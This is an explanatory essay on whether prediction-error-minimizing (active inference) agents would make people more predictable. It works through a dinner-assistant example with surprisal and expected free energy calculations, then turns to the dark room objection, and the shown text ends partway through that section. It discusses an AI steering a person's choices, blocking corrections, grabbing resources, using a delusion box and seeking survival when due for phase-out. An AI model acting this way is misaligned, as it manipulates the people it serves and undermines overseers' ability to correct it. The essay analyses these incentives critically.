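# Would agents that minimize prediction error make people and their surroundings more predictable?

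## Surprise, prediction error and the worry about predictability

A prediction-error-minimizing agent chooses its beliefs and actions to reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it observes. The best-known theory of such agents is active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's name for the idea that perception and action serve the same purpose. According to this theory, an agent perceives well when its beliefs account for what it senses, and it acts well when it then senses what it expected. Friston and his followers offer the theory mainly as an account of brains and other living things. Engineers have since used it to design robots and computer interfaces, and a few authors propose it as a basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

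The worry is that an agent could reduce its prediction error by acting on people to make them more predictable. For example, a household assistant might order dinner for one person and be scored only on how well it predicts what the person will choose. The person switches between two favourite dishes with no obvious pattern. The assistant could study the person until it can tell each morning which dish they will choose that evening. It could also let the ingredients for one dish run out and put the other at the top of every menu, until the person eats the same thing every day and its predictions are always right. Both methods reduce the error, but the second makes the person worse off. Whether such an agent has a reason to use the second method, and how strong that reason is, depends on some definitions that are easy to confuse.

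### Surprisal, entropy and free energy

Surprisal measures how badly a single observation fits a model. If the model gives observation o the probability p(o), its surprisal is

−ln p(o)

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Say the person picks dish A on 70% of days and dish B on 30%, and the assistant's model has these figures right. An evening with A then costs the assistant 0.36 nats and an evening with B costs it 1.20.

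In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, an introduction to the theory for outsiders, McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015) warn against confusing surprisal with the psychological phenomenon of surprise. Any particular deal of thirteen cards has a very high surprisal, but it doesn't surprise people. Writers on active inference also use "surprise" more narrowly, for something both unexpected and unwelcome. In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) give the example of a human being who is "surprised" to find their body temperature at 35°C.

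Entropy is the average surprisal of a source, and so a measure of how varied its outcomes are:

H(O) = −Σ p(o) ln p(o)

For the two dishes this comes to 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or 0.61 nats. A person who chose by tossing a fair coin would reach the maximum for two options, 0.69, and a person who always ate A would have an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy is the variation that remains once some other information K is known:

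H(O | K) = −Σ p(o, k) ln p(o | k)

Now suppose the person's choice depends on their mood. They want B on days when their mood is low, which is three days in ten, and A on the rest. One assistant learns to recognize the mood each morning. Another ignores it and steers the person to A every day.

| | Entropy of the person's choice | Conditional entropy, given what the assistant knows |
|---|---|---|
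| At the start | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| The assistant learns the mood | 0.61 | 0 |
| The assistant steers the person to A | 0 | 0 |

Both assistants end up with forecasts that never miss, so a score based only on the last column is the same for both. But the person whose mood the assistant has learned makes choices as varied as before, and a stranger who didn't know the mood and always guessed A would be wrong on three evenings in ten. The same stranger could predict the steered person's dinner perfectly. Only steering has made the person more predictable in the sense that worries people. The gap between the two columns, entropy minus conditional entropy, is the information that the assistant's knowledge carries about the choice. It is 0.61 nats for the assistant that learned and 0 for the one that steered, because the steered person's choice no longer varies.

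The tie between the two assistants also slightly overstates how well learning scores. If every observation counts towards the score, an assistant that reads the mood from the person's face has to predict faces as well as dinners. The joint entropy of mood and dish is the entropy of the mood plus the conditional entropy of the dish given the mood, which here is 0.61 + 0. Reading the face moves the surprisal from the evening to the morning without reducing the total. An assistant that never looks at the face and serves A every day has a total of 0. The comparison therefore depends largely on whether a design treats the clue as something to predict or as information that doesn't count towards the score, and on whether it gives separate credit for finding things out, as the planning objective in active inference does.

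Mood seldom determines a choice completely, either. Suppose the person is relaxed on half the days and tense on the other half, and orders A on 95% of relaxed days and 45% of tense ones. The overall share of A is still 70%. For an assistant that knows the mood perfectly, the conditional entropy is now 0.44 nats, and learning cannot reduce it further unless the assistant finds another clue. Steering the person's choice would still reduce it to 0. Any incentive to steer comes from this remaining entropy, which is largest for the people whom the assistant finds hardest to predict.

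An assistant that reasons about moods has a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of hidden causes and of the observations that they produce. With x for the hidden cause, the model is the joint probability

p(x, o) = p(o | x) p(x)

where p(x) holds how common each mood is and p(o | x) how often each dish follows from it. To work out the surprisal of an observation from such a model, an agent has to add up the contributions of all the hidden causes that might lie behind it. For two moods that is easy, and for a realistic world it is hopeless. Active inference therefore works with a substitute, the free energy. Let q(x) be the agent's current belief about the hidden cause. In the form that McGregor and colleagues use to explain perception, the free energy is

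F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x | o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's belief is from the one exact Bayesian reasoning would give it after the observation. The second term is the surprisal. Because a divergence is never negative, F is an upper bound on the surprisal, and an agent that reduces F lowers that bound. The agent can calculate F without knowing either term separately, because their sum depends only on q and the generative model.

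One evening, the relaxed-or-tense person orders B, which has a surprisal of 1.2 nats. The assistant has not yet thought about the order and still considers the two moods equally likely. Its free energy is about 1.8 nats, which is the surprisal plus a divergence of 0.6 because its belief is out of date. When it concludes that the person is tense with a probability of 92%, the divergence falls to zero. Thinking further about this evening's mood cannot lower the remaining 1.2 nats, but a different model of the person or a different dinner might.

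The last of the basic notions is the prior preference, which is how a goal enters a theory that speaks only of probabilities. It is a probability distribution over observations, p(o | C), where C stands for the agent's preferences, and it codes what the agent wants as what it expects. The cost of an outcome is

−ln p(o | C)

An assistant whose prior preference gives 99% probability to "the person is content" incurs 0.01 nats of surprise when the person is content and 4.6 nats when not. The goal is a distribution over outcomes, so a designer can make it as narrow or as broad as she likes. The formalism allows a preference that spreads probability across two dishes just as it allows a preference for one.

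McGregor and colleagues suggest the word "expectance" for this mixture of prediction and intention. In their example, an agent expects its arm to move left, but the arm stays where it is. It makes sense for the agent to revise the expectation if it was a prediction, or to pull harder if it was an intention. The original mathematics doesn't mark the expectation in advance as either one, and both responses happen at once. An agent whose arm meets an obstacle may therefore partly revise what it expects and partly move the arm.

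### Three ways to cut prediction error

An agent's average surprisal is the entropy of the source plus the divergence between the source and the agent's model of it. One way to reduce prediction error, then, is to revise the model. If an assistant starts out believing the two dishes equally likely, its average surprisal is 0.69 nats an evening. Once it learns that the person chooses one dish 70% of the time and the other 30%, the average falls to 0.61. It can reduce this further by using clues such as the person's mood. Nobody objects to this on grounds of predictability, though privacy is a separate concern, because the person goes on choosing exactly as before.

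Alternatively, the agent can keep its model and move to surroundings that are easier to predict. The toy agent that McGregor and colleagues built can act only in this way. It lives on a ring of cells with a chemical that is strongest in one cell and fades with distance. It has a sensor that reads high or low and a motor that tries to step one way or the other, and its designers gave it a "desire" to be at a certain spot relative to the source. It moves to where the readings should fit its model, and its actions don't change the chemical.

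Moving away can be harmless, as it is on the ring, or it can defeat the purpose of the machine. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) repeats a stock example from the safety literature, in which a cleaning robot loses reward whenever its sensors register a mess. The robot may avoid looking at messy rooms or switch off its camera, which leaves the rooms dirty. Similarly, the dinner assistant could transfer itself to a neighbour who eats the same dinner every night. An old objection to the whole theory is that, in the extreme case, the agent would retreat to a dark and silent room.

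Ring and Orseau formalized a similar escape in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box", a device through which an agent can rewrite its own inputs before they reach it, and compared four idealized agents that differ in what they value. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarizes the argument, the prediction-seeking agent, which values correct predictions, will choose to use the box because the box's output is more predictable than the environment's. The knowledge-seeking agent, roughly its opposite, seeks environments of which it has no prior knowledge. It will not consistently choose the box, because if the code it puts there cannot produce truly random output and the world outside is still unpredictable, the world is more interesting to it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cautions that these arguments have the form of proofs but are not complete ones. They also concern agents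 with idealized powers of reasoning. Still, they establish fairly clearly that an agent that values only predictability, and can get it by cutting itself off from the world, has no reason of its own to stay in touch with it.

The third way, in which the agent stays where it is and changes the surroundings until they fit its predictions, matters most for other people. Proponents of active inference describe this openly and mostly as a virtue. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021), a paper on people working alongside robots, describes action as modifying the causes of what an agent senses and so altering the dynamics of the system "to make them more predictable (i.e., less surprising)". The paper then says that exploration also makes behaviour more predictable, because people handle objects freely to improve their models of how the objects behave. But these are different processes. A child who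 learns how a ball bounces can predict it better without changing it, whereas letting the air out changes how the ball behaves. In the terms used for the dinner table, exploration lowers the conditional entropy but not the entropy, while altering the dynamics can lower both.

Murray-Smith and colleagues compare the second sort of change to niche construction, in which organisms reshape their habitat to suit themselves. An agent puts in effort now to simplify its future environment and make its existence "more predictable and controllable". Their examples are mild, such as sorting the documents on a desktop into clusters. But their subject is interaction between people and computers, and in one arrangement they consider, an active inference system serves a real user, who is part of the system's environment. If the system acts on its environment to make it more predictable, it may therefore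 act on the user for that purpose. Murray-Smith and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they stress that the system's preferences ought to line up with the user's. They do expect, though, that a pair of such agents "will bring their joint system into a mutually predictable region", and they count this as a practical advantage, since neither side then has to model the other's outlying behaviour. This expectation is theoretical, and the paper reports no implementation. It also leaves open whether the computer would learn the person's habits or the person would give up the habits that the computer could not learn.

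Murray-Smith and colleagues argue that minimizing surprise need not drive agents into a narrow routine, because an agent that minimizes surprise over the long run will seek out what it does not yet understand. Their argument does not cover what the agent will do about variation that it has explored thoroughly and still cannot predict.

### The worry stated, and the opposite claim

Kiefer gives the most drastic version of the worry. He imagines a powerful next-token predictor, a system trained to guess the next piece of a text, image or sound, that can also condition its guesses on its own earlier outputs. Such a system "could in theory learn to commandeer resources" so that it received only inputs that were easy to predict. In a footnote, he jokes that this is called active inference in polite circles. He is joking about his own field, since he works partly at an institute that develops active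 inference systems.

He takes the possibility seriously because a good predictor of human text may have to implicitly simulate the people who wrote it. A system that can do this and model its own part in a long exchange might also learn to influence the replies it receives. A forum post, *a case for llms as self predictors*, similarly treats language models' outputs as actions that create a feedback loop between the predictor and its surroundings. The incentive is easier to identify for forecasters who advise a decision maker and are scored on accuracy. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, finds that such a forecaster gains by manipulating the decision maker towards the more predictable action.

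Still, Kiefer's scenario is a conjecture, and it requires a system whose outputs shape its later inputs and that selects its outputs for that effect. Training on a fixed body of text does not by itself teach or reward such steering, because the predictor's guesses have no effect on what it reads next. Kiefer doubts that present systems are agents in the required sense. His essay mainly argues that digital programs lack motivation of their own, which he takes as a reason to doubt that they would become successful schemers. He uses the resource-grabbing predictor to illustrate where concern about badly specified objectives leads, and does not forecast it.

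The worry requires fewer assumptions for active inference agents, because they are designed to minimize surprise and the drive doesn't have to arise by accident. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026), a paper on AI safety, defines surprise as negative log likelihood and describes an agent that wants to be in a state where "each action has a predictable result". An agent can satisfy that wish by understanding the world well or by living in a world where little happens.

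Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, sees the same drive as a reason for confidence. Wen proposes a hierarchy of agents that use a large language model to represent their beliefs and preferences in ordinary language, with human values at the top and more specific preferences derived from them. Wen argues that minimizing surprise amounts to a "natural" risk aversion. A reward maximizer may try anything that promises a higher score, including exploits its designers never foresaw, whereas an agent that seeks a stable and predictable world should avoid reckless experiments and cope better when conditions change. Wen also expects such an agent to be corrigible, meaning that it would accept correction from the people in charge of it.

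This has some merit, because reward may have no upper limit, so an agent can always seek more of it, while the surprisal of a choice between two dishes cannot fall below 0. Kiefer allows that "a 'paperclip stabilizer' is perhaps less threatening than a 'paperclip maximizer'", referring to the thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Caution about drastic and unpredictable side effects is also useful in a powerful system. However, the lower limit on surprisal restricts only how much the agent can gain, not what it may do to stay at that limit, and keeping a person on dish A for ten years could take a lot of intervention.

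The claim about correction is weaker. Wen writes that active inference agents act to resolve unexpected observations. A correction from a human overseer is an unexpected observation, and the agent can resolve it either by accepting the correction and changing its model or by preventing further corrections. Minimizing surprise does not by itself favour the first. If the agent in Wen's design did accept the correction, it would be because of the preferences people had written into it and because people could read those preferences. These may well be good features, but a designer could add them to a system that minimized something else.

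Wen's proposal is conceptual. He calls its predictions hypothetical, and when he wrote, he had not yet run the experiments he outlines, which would use a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. He also expects his agents to show instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to adopt the same intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and staying in operation. He thinks that readable preferences and an auditable record of each agent's performance would limit this. He wants future experimenters to watch for, among other things, survival strategies in obsolete agents that are due to be phased out.

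## What the planning objective rewards and penalizes

An active inference agent can calculate the free energy of an observation only after making it. To compare plans, the agent therefore predicts what it would observe under each one and gives the plan a score, the expected free energy, where lower is better. The dinner assistant steers the person to dish A if that plan scores lower than leaving them alone. Wen's hope that such agents will be cautious and the worry that they will make people predictable are both claims about this score.

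### Two ways to write one score

Let π stand for a plan. From its generative model the agent predicts which hidden causes will be at work under the plan, q(x | π), and what it will observe as a result, q(o | π). The expected free energy is

G(π) = D[q(o | π) ‖ p(o | C)] + E[H(p(o | x))]

The divergence is the risk, which measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. The other term, the ambiguity, is the conditional entropy H(O | X). This is the entropy of the observations that each hidden cause produces, averaged over the causes that the agent predicts. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, give the example of turning on the light in a dark room, which lowers ambiguity because what the agent sees then depends closely on what is there.

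Many papers write the score in another way:

G(π) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − E[D(q(x | o, π) ‖ q(x | π))]

Here −E[ln p(o | C)] measures how improbable the predicted outcomes are, on average, under the prior preference. The remaining expectation is the epistemic value, which is how far the agent expects the observation to move its beliefs about hidden causes. It is subtracted, so a plan that is expected to provide more information gets a lower score.

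The two expressions are equal, and the proof is short. By the definition of a divergence, the risk is the average cost minus the entropy of the predicted observations:

D[q(o | π) ‖ p(o | C)] = −E[ln p(o | C)] − H(O)

Adding the ambiguity gives

G(π) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − [H(O) − H(O | X)]

The difference in square brackets is the mutual information between hidden causes and observations. By Bayes' rule, it equals the expected divergence of the agent's beliefs after the observation from its beliefs before it, which is the epistemic value. This equality holds only if the belief q(x | o, π) is the exact Bayesian posterior. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) note in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that if the agent only approximates the posterior, another divergence term measures the approximation error.

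Other versions exist, and they do not all agree. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) lists four and finds a single definition that yields them all. Nobody has yet justified that definition from first principles, and it restricts what the agent may prefer, because some versions place the preferences on hidden causes instead of observations. Suppose the person orders B most often when tense, on 55% of tense evenings, and the assistant has no way to make B more frequent. If a designer wants B on 60% of evenings, no mixture of moods could produce that rate. The two expressions above place the preference on observations and agree with each other whatever the designer prefers.

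### Which terms favour order

The ambiguity term favours order because it penalizes plans that lead to noisy situations. As Champion and colleagues put it, the term encourages the agent to visit states in which it knows what to expect. Ambiguity falls when the agent gets a better view of the world or when the world varies less.

The average surprisal under the prior preference also favours order. Suppose the designer has copied the person's habits into that preference, which gives A 70% and B 30%. As before, A has a surprisal of 0.36 nats and B 1.20. The average is lowest when A happens every evening, so that is the best possible result on this term alone, even though the person now chooses B 30% of the time.

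The objective rewards variety through the entropy term H(O) in the risk. The risk is 0 when the predicted dinners match the preferred 70–30 split, 0.06 when the split is 85–15, and 0.36 when the person eats only A. Champion and colleagues describe a similar entropy term as one that "keeps our options open". *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026), an introduction for engineers, builds the term into the agent as a prior belief in favour of plans with varied futures, so that the agent stays flexible and does not commit too early.

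In both descriptions, the variety is among the hidden states that the agent forecasts. The options that stay open are the agent's, and a person's freedom to vary affects the sum only if the agent's model represents it.

The ambiguity also offsets the entropy H(O). If hidden causes explain all the variation in the person's dinners, the ambiguity is 0 and the entropy counts in full. If they explain none of it, the ambiguity equals the entropy, so the two cancel and only the average cost remains.

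### The two dishes in numbers

The following figures are hand calculations from the formula, not results from a published simulation. The prior preference again copies the person's habits, (0.7, 0.3), and the assistant is planning a single dinner. It can steer the person to dish A with certainty or leave them alone. Only the dish counts as an observation. If the assistant leaves the person alone, the score depends on how it models their choice. In one model, the person's mood determines the dish, and the assistant does not yet know tonight's mood. In the other, the choice is random.

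| Plan | Average cost | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to A | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Leave alone, and the choice reveals the mood | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave alone, and the choice is noise | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The assistant that expects to learn the mood from the order leaves the person alone, by a margin of 0.36 nats. The assistant whose model treats the choice as noise steers, by a margin of 0.25 nats. The person behaves the same way in both cases, and both assistants give A a 70% probability. So, at least while the mood is hidden, the objective leads an assistant to suppress variety only when its model can't explain it. The comparison changes if the assistant already knows the mood, because it then has nothing left to learn from the order.

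An assistant that partly understands a person may still steer them. The relaxed-or-tense person's mood only partly determines the dish, so an assistant unsure of tonight's mood would learn 0.17 nats from the order, and the remaining 0.44 would be ambiguity. Leaving the person alone therefore scores 0.44, and the assistant still prefers steering, which scores 0.36 (lower is better). It would leave the choice to the person only if its model explained at least 0.25 of the 0.61 nats, or about two fifths of the variation, and this model explains a little over a quarter.

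How much a margin of 0.25 matters depends on how the agent turns scores into actions. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, a mathematical synthesis of the theory, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) make the probability of a plan proportional to e^(−G). With only these two plans to choose from, the assistant that finds the person random would pick steering 56% of the time. But scores add up over time, so if it compares a month of steering with a month of leaving the person alone, the margin grows to 7.6 nats and the probability of steering exceeds 99.9%. An agent that always takes the best-scoring plan would steer from the first evening.

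The result in the example doesn't depend on the exact figures. When the preference copies the person's habits and the model treats the choices as noise, leaving the person alone incurs the average of the outcomes' penalties, while steering the person incurs only the smallest one. The smallest penalty is below the average unless the person chooses all the options equally often, in which case the two are equal. The formula also has no penalty for interfering. A designer who wants one has to write it into the preferences, or perhaps let the preferences vary with the person's mood.

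### People whom the model represents poorly

"Noise" here means variation that the assistant's model can't predict, even if it follows a regular pattern. A nurse on rotating shifts may choose B after every night shift and A on all other days, so anyone who knew her timetable could predict her choices. But if the designers fitted the model to people who work office hours, it may have no variable for shifts and would treat her dinners as random. The assistant would then have a reason to steer her that it would not have with an office worker whose moods it can represent.

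The incentive to steer grows if the preferences also come from other people. Suppose the assistant keeps the preference (0.7, 0.3) but serves someone with the opposite habits, who eats B on seven evenings in ten. If the model treats those choices as noise, leaving this person alone scores 0.95 against 0.36 for steering, so the margin in favor of steering rises from 0.25 to 0.59. Even if the model explains the choices completely, leaving the person alone is only slightly favored, at 0.34 against 0.36. People with unusual habits are therefore more likely to be steered, both because their choices are harder for the model to explain and because those choices are further from what it codes as desirable.

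An agent that knew little about the nurse would try to find out more if its model contained a hidden cause that it was unsure about. This fits De Vries's remark that models that predict accurately tend to favour goal-directed plans, while models that predict poorly "naturally favor information-seeking policies". The model that treats her choices as noise also predicts poorly, but it assigns no value to watching her, because it contains nothing that her behaviour could reveal.

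Representing the same choice differently in the model is enough to change the result. Suppose the assistant's model includes a hidden variable, "tonight's whim", that fully determines the dish. Each evening it is drawn afresh, with a 70% probability of A and 30% of B. This model makes the same forecasts as the one that treats the choice as noise, and no record of dinners could show which is correct. But the dish now reveals the whim, so the epistemic value is 0.61 and the score for leaving the person alone falls from 0.61 to 0. The person keeps their choice because the assistant gets credit for learning the whim, even though that information will be useless tomorrow.

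A designer could use this deliberately, by giving the people in the model a hidden variable for their whims. She could also remove the protection by accident, for instance by merging that variable into the noise to simplify the model. Testing the agent's forecasts would not reveal the difference.

### How other objectives score the same dinner

Active inference agents are often said to minimize surprise, which can mean several things for planning. If the agent measures surprisal against its own forecast of what the plan will bring, surprisal is 0 for steering, because the agent knows the person will eat A, and 0.61 for leaving the person alone. If it measures surprisal against the prior preference, surprisal is 0.36 for steering and 0.61 for leaving the person alone. Neither version rewards gaining information, so the agent steers whether or not it could explain the choice.

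Millidge and colleagues extended the ordinary free energy into the future and obtained a quantity they call the free energy of the future. It is an upper bound on the expected surprisal of outcomes under the agent's preferences, and it equals that surprisal when the posterior is exact. It penalizes information gain, so an agent that minimizes it pursues its goals while exploring as little as possible. Subtracting the expected information gain turns it into the expected free energy. They conclude that the curiosity of active inference agents is built into the formula and does not follow from minimizing free energy.

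De Vries disputes part of this, showing that an agent can arrive at the expected free energy by ordinary variational inference, the approximate Bayesian method behind free energy, without a new principle for planning. His derivation works because he first adds "epistemic" priors to the agent's model, which are beliefs that favour varied futures and informative observations. On either account, someone has to build curiosity into the agent, and whether they do matters a great deal for the person with the hidden mood.

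*Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) presents expected free energy as an upper bound on expected surprisal, so lowering it would also limit expected surprisal. Millidge and colleagues find that it is a lower bound when the posterior is accurate. The hidden-mood case is consistent with their finding, since leaving the person alone has an expected free energy of 0 and an expected surprisal of 0.61. Steering the person would lower expected surprisal to 0.36, but the agent rejects it. Minimizing expected free energy is therefore not the same as minimizing expected surprisal, and arguments that equate the two overstate how strongly the agent favors order in this case.

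As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues propose the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires. Of the objectives compared here, it is the gentlest on the person at the table, although they describe the idea behind it as "forcing reality to unfold" according to the agent's preferences. It equals the expected free energy minus the ambiguity, so with an exact posterior only the risk is left, and leaving the person alone scores 0 whether or not the model can explain the person's choice.

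| Objective | Steer to A | Leave alone, mood revealed | Leave alone, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal against the agent's forecast | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Surprisal against the preference | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Expected free energy | 0.36 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

The row for surprisal against the preference also describes an ordinary reward maximizer whose reward for each dish is ln p(o | C). In the noise case, the expected free energy gives the same scores. An active inference agent that cannot explain a person therefore treats that person the same way a reward maximizer with the same preferences would. In that case it doesn't get the credit for variety that the risk term would otherwise supply.

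How much variety the free energy of the expected future tolerates depends on the preference. If the designer sets a preferred probability of 99% for A, steering the person scores better than leaving them alone (0.01 against 0.78), even when the model explains every choice. The expected free energy gives the same two scores in the hidden-mood case, so neither objective protects variety that the preference strongly disfavours.

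The problem can get worse when the preferences are over hidden states instead of outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues use this as their basic version and show that its risk equals the risk over outcomes plus a further divergence. They assume this divergence is small when they switch between the two versions, but it may not be small in the dinner example. If the designer states preferences only about the person's moods, and steering doesn't change those moods, steering adds no risk. For choices that the model treats as noise, the gap between the plans then widens from 0.25 to the full 0.61.

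The last variant adds a reward for learning about the model itself. The epistemic value in the two-dish example concerns a hidden state, tonight's mood. An agent may also be unsure of the model's parameters, such as how often this person chooses A, and many versions of the objective subtract a novelty term for how much a plan would teach the agent about those parameters. Tschantz and colleagues included such a term in agents built from neural networks and tested them on three simulated control tasks, none of which involved people. They report that the agents explored efficiently and needed about a tenth as much experience as a strong conventional baseline.

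Novelty keeps the dinner assistant from steering only while it has very little evidence about the person's choices. Suppose it treats each choice as noise and is as unsure of the 70% figure as if that figure came from a single past dinner. If it represents this belief in the standard way, with a running count for each dish, the next free choice carries 0.28 nats of novelty. The score for leaving the person alone falls to 0.33, just below the 0.36 for steering, so the assistant leaves the person alone. With a belief that carries the weight of two dinners the score is 0.43, and with ten it is 0.56, so the assistant steers. Planning further ahead doesn't prevent this, because the assistant learns less about the frequency from each additional dinner, while the advantage of steering, apart from novelty, stays at 0.25 nats an evening.

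### The claim that the objective is safe

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) draw a much more favourable conclusion from the same formula. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, they write that active inference "provides a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". They give three reasons. People can explain the agent's behaviour as a mix of exploiting and exploring under a model of the world, users can write the agent's goals and commitments into that model explicitly, and minimizing risk leads to risk-averse decisions. They consider risk aversion crucial where mistakes could be catastrophic, as in robot-assisted surgery.

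Their example is a T-shaped maze in which an agent starts in the middle and has two moves. One of the top arms pays $1,000 for each step spent there and the other costs $1,000, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A cue in the bottom arm shows which one pays. The active inference agent checks the cue, moves to the paying arm and finishes with $1,000 for certain. An agent that maximizes reward plus information gain is as likely to try a top arm immediately as to check the cue first, and trying a top arm may leave it with $2,000 or with nothing. An agent that maximizes only expected reward rates all the opening moves equally and picks one at random.

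The maze is weaker evidence than it seems, because going for the cue and gambling on a top arm both earn $1,000 on average over the two moves. The agents differ only in how they break the tie. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the rewards, such as making the loss $1,001 and charging $1 for staying in the middle, would make the reward maximizers behave exactly like the active inference agent. Their objection that tuning rewards by hand becomes impractical in complex settings is fair, but someone has to specify an active inference agent's preferences too, and the dinner example shows how much can depend on the details.

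Risk aversion, in their sense, means avoiding outcomes that the agent's preferences disfavour. In the maze, that outcome is losing $1,000, which everybody would want to avoid. At the dinner table, it is dish B. The assistant that treats the person's choices as noise avoids B by taking the choice away. This is cautious by the formula's standards because it replaces an uncertain result with a certain, favoured one. Surgery is like the maze because patient and surgeon agree on which outcomes are bad. The argument applies less well when the variation is in another person's behaviour and has value for that person.

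A designer can repair the example using the second reason, explicit goals. She can have the assistant also observe whether the person chose for themselves, and give it a preference that assigns 99% probability to "yes". Steering now incurs a further penalty of 4.6 nats, and the assistant leaves the person alone even if it finds them quite random. This is an advantage of writing preferences down, but it works only for harms that the designer has thought of and the assistant can observe. As in Wen's proposal, the safety then comes from the preferences the designer wrote.

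Da Costa and colleagues also describe their framework as universal, since any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. If so, the framework covers reckless agents as well as careful ones, and the form of the objective cannot make an agent safe. They note that minimizing ambiguity introduces a bias called the "streetlight effect", after the person who looks for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. An assistant with this bias will tend to prefer situations in which people are easy to read.

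Their case for explainability is stronger. An engineer who inspected the steering assistant could see that it had assigned 0.61 nats of ambiguity to the person's free choice and that this figure changed its decision. A reward maximizer's score alone would not show that. But to find the mistake, the engineer would still have to know that the nurse works shifts. And a model made of large neural networks may have no variable with a readable name to check.

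## The dark room objection and the reply from curiosity

An agent that favours situations it can easily predict could look for a place where nothing happens. Critics have argued for more than a decade that active inference implies this. If action serves only to reduce surprise, they say, the agent should shut itself in a dark, silent room, where no observation can contradict its predictions. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) describes a creature drawn to quiet corners where its "sad, simple predictions" of darkness, silence and lack of food all come true.

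People don't live like this, so critics treat the objection as evidence against active inference as a theory of the mind. The objection also matters for the dinner assistant, because a person it has steered is like a dark room where the assistant's forecasts cannot fail. Defenders of the theory reply either that creatures like us don't expect dark rooms or that a far-sighted agent is curious. Either reply can explain why an agent would leave the room, but neither yet shows that it wouldn't steer people.

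### A room that meets every need

Hunger would not give an agent that minimized only prediction error a reason to eat, because the agent could predict the hunger. Sun and Firestone (2020) argue this in *The Dark Room Problem* against the obvious answer that the agent would get hungry. They cite the philosopher Colin Klein, who remarked that he could predict his hunger perfectly well while lying in the dark: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

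Defenders may answer that living things expect to be fed and warm, so starvation surprises them however steadily it approaches. Sun and Firestone counter this in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) with a "Homeostatic Room", which has a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and equipment for every other bodily function. The occupant's body is always in the state it expects, and nothing else ever happens. Sun and Firestone doubt that anyone would stay. This version of the objection is harder to answer because bodily needs no longer give the occupant a reason to leave.

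*The Problems with Prediction* divides the objection into three complaints. The first is that a surprise minimizer should avoid stimulation, the second is that it has no reason to play or explore, and the third is that the theory can answer the first two only by becoming trivial. An answer to one complaint may not answer the others.

### Surprise depends on the model

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present the debate as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, as the physicist, distinguishes the entropy of the sensations themselves, H(s), from their average surprise under the agent's model m, H(s | m). A dark room makes H(s) low, but H(s | m) can still be high there.

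An agent's model might give darkness a probability of 1% and divide the other 99% equally among ten outdoor scenes. The dark room has an entropy of 0, but each glance at the dark gives the agent 4.6 nats of surprise. Wandering among the ten scenes has an entropy of 2.3 nats but gives only about 2.3 nats of surprise per glance, so the agent leaves. An animal that evolved in caves would find the dark less surprising than the outdoor scenes, so it would stay. Friston and colleagues accept this and point out that such animals exist.

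But the agent could also leave the room, pick one of the ten scenes and stare at it forever, and its surprise would still be 2.3 nats per glance. If that scene is slightly more probable than the rest, at 12%, the surprise from staring is only 2.1 nats, less than from wandering. A model that spreads its probability over many scenes doesn't prevent this, because average surprise is lowest when the agent always sees the most probable one. The dinner assistant gains from serving only dish A for the same reason.

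Thornton, the information theorist, gives a similar example of robots meant to film a football match. They all minimize surprise, but they assign probabilities in different ways. One expects every part of an image to have texture, so it searches the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, the least surprising sight available to it. Another has a human-like understanding of football. When it detects a pink elephant on the pitch, it flees to somewhere more predictable. Thornton concludes that surprise reduction is compatible with almost any behaviour unless we specify where the probabilities come from.

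Friston answers that the probabilities are part of the model, and that evolution or a robot's designer will select the model with the lowest average free energy. The philosopher Clark objects that this assumes a particular job for the robot and a period over which to take the average. The designers of a household assistant choose both the job and the period, and low free energy would be a risky standard. If they tested prototypes in real homes and kept the one whose observations best fitted its model, they might well keep the one whose household had become easiest to predict.

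Friston's answer to the staring agent is that a good model of a changing world must predict change. An agent that expects each view to differ from the last would find a fixed view surprising. But this answer requires expectations about sequences of observations, and a preference over single dinners doesn't include any.

### Predictions that do the work of desires

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) develop this reply in *Controlled Optimism*, adding that an agent's predictions have to be optimistic. A starving animal still expects a normal level of blood sugar, and the mismatch drives it to look for food. Such expectations can be about more than the body, so a person who expects to see friends or go hiking will also leave the Homeostatic Room.

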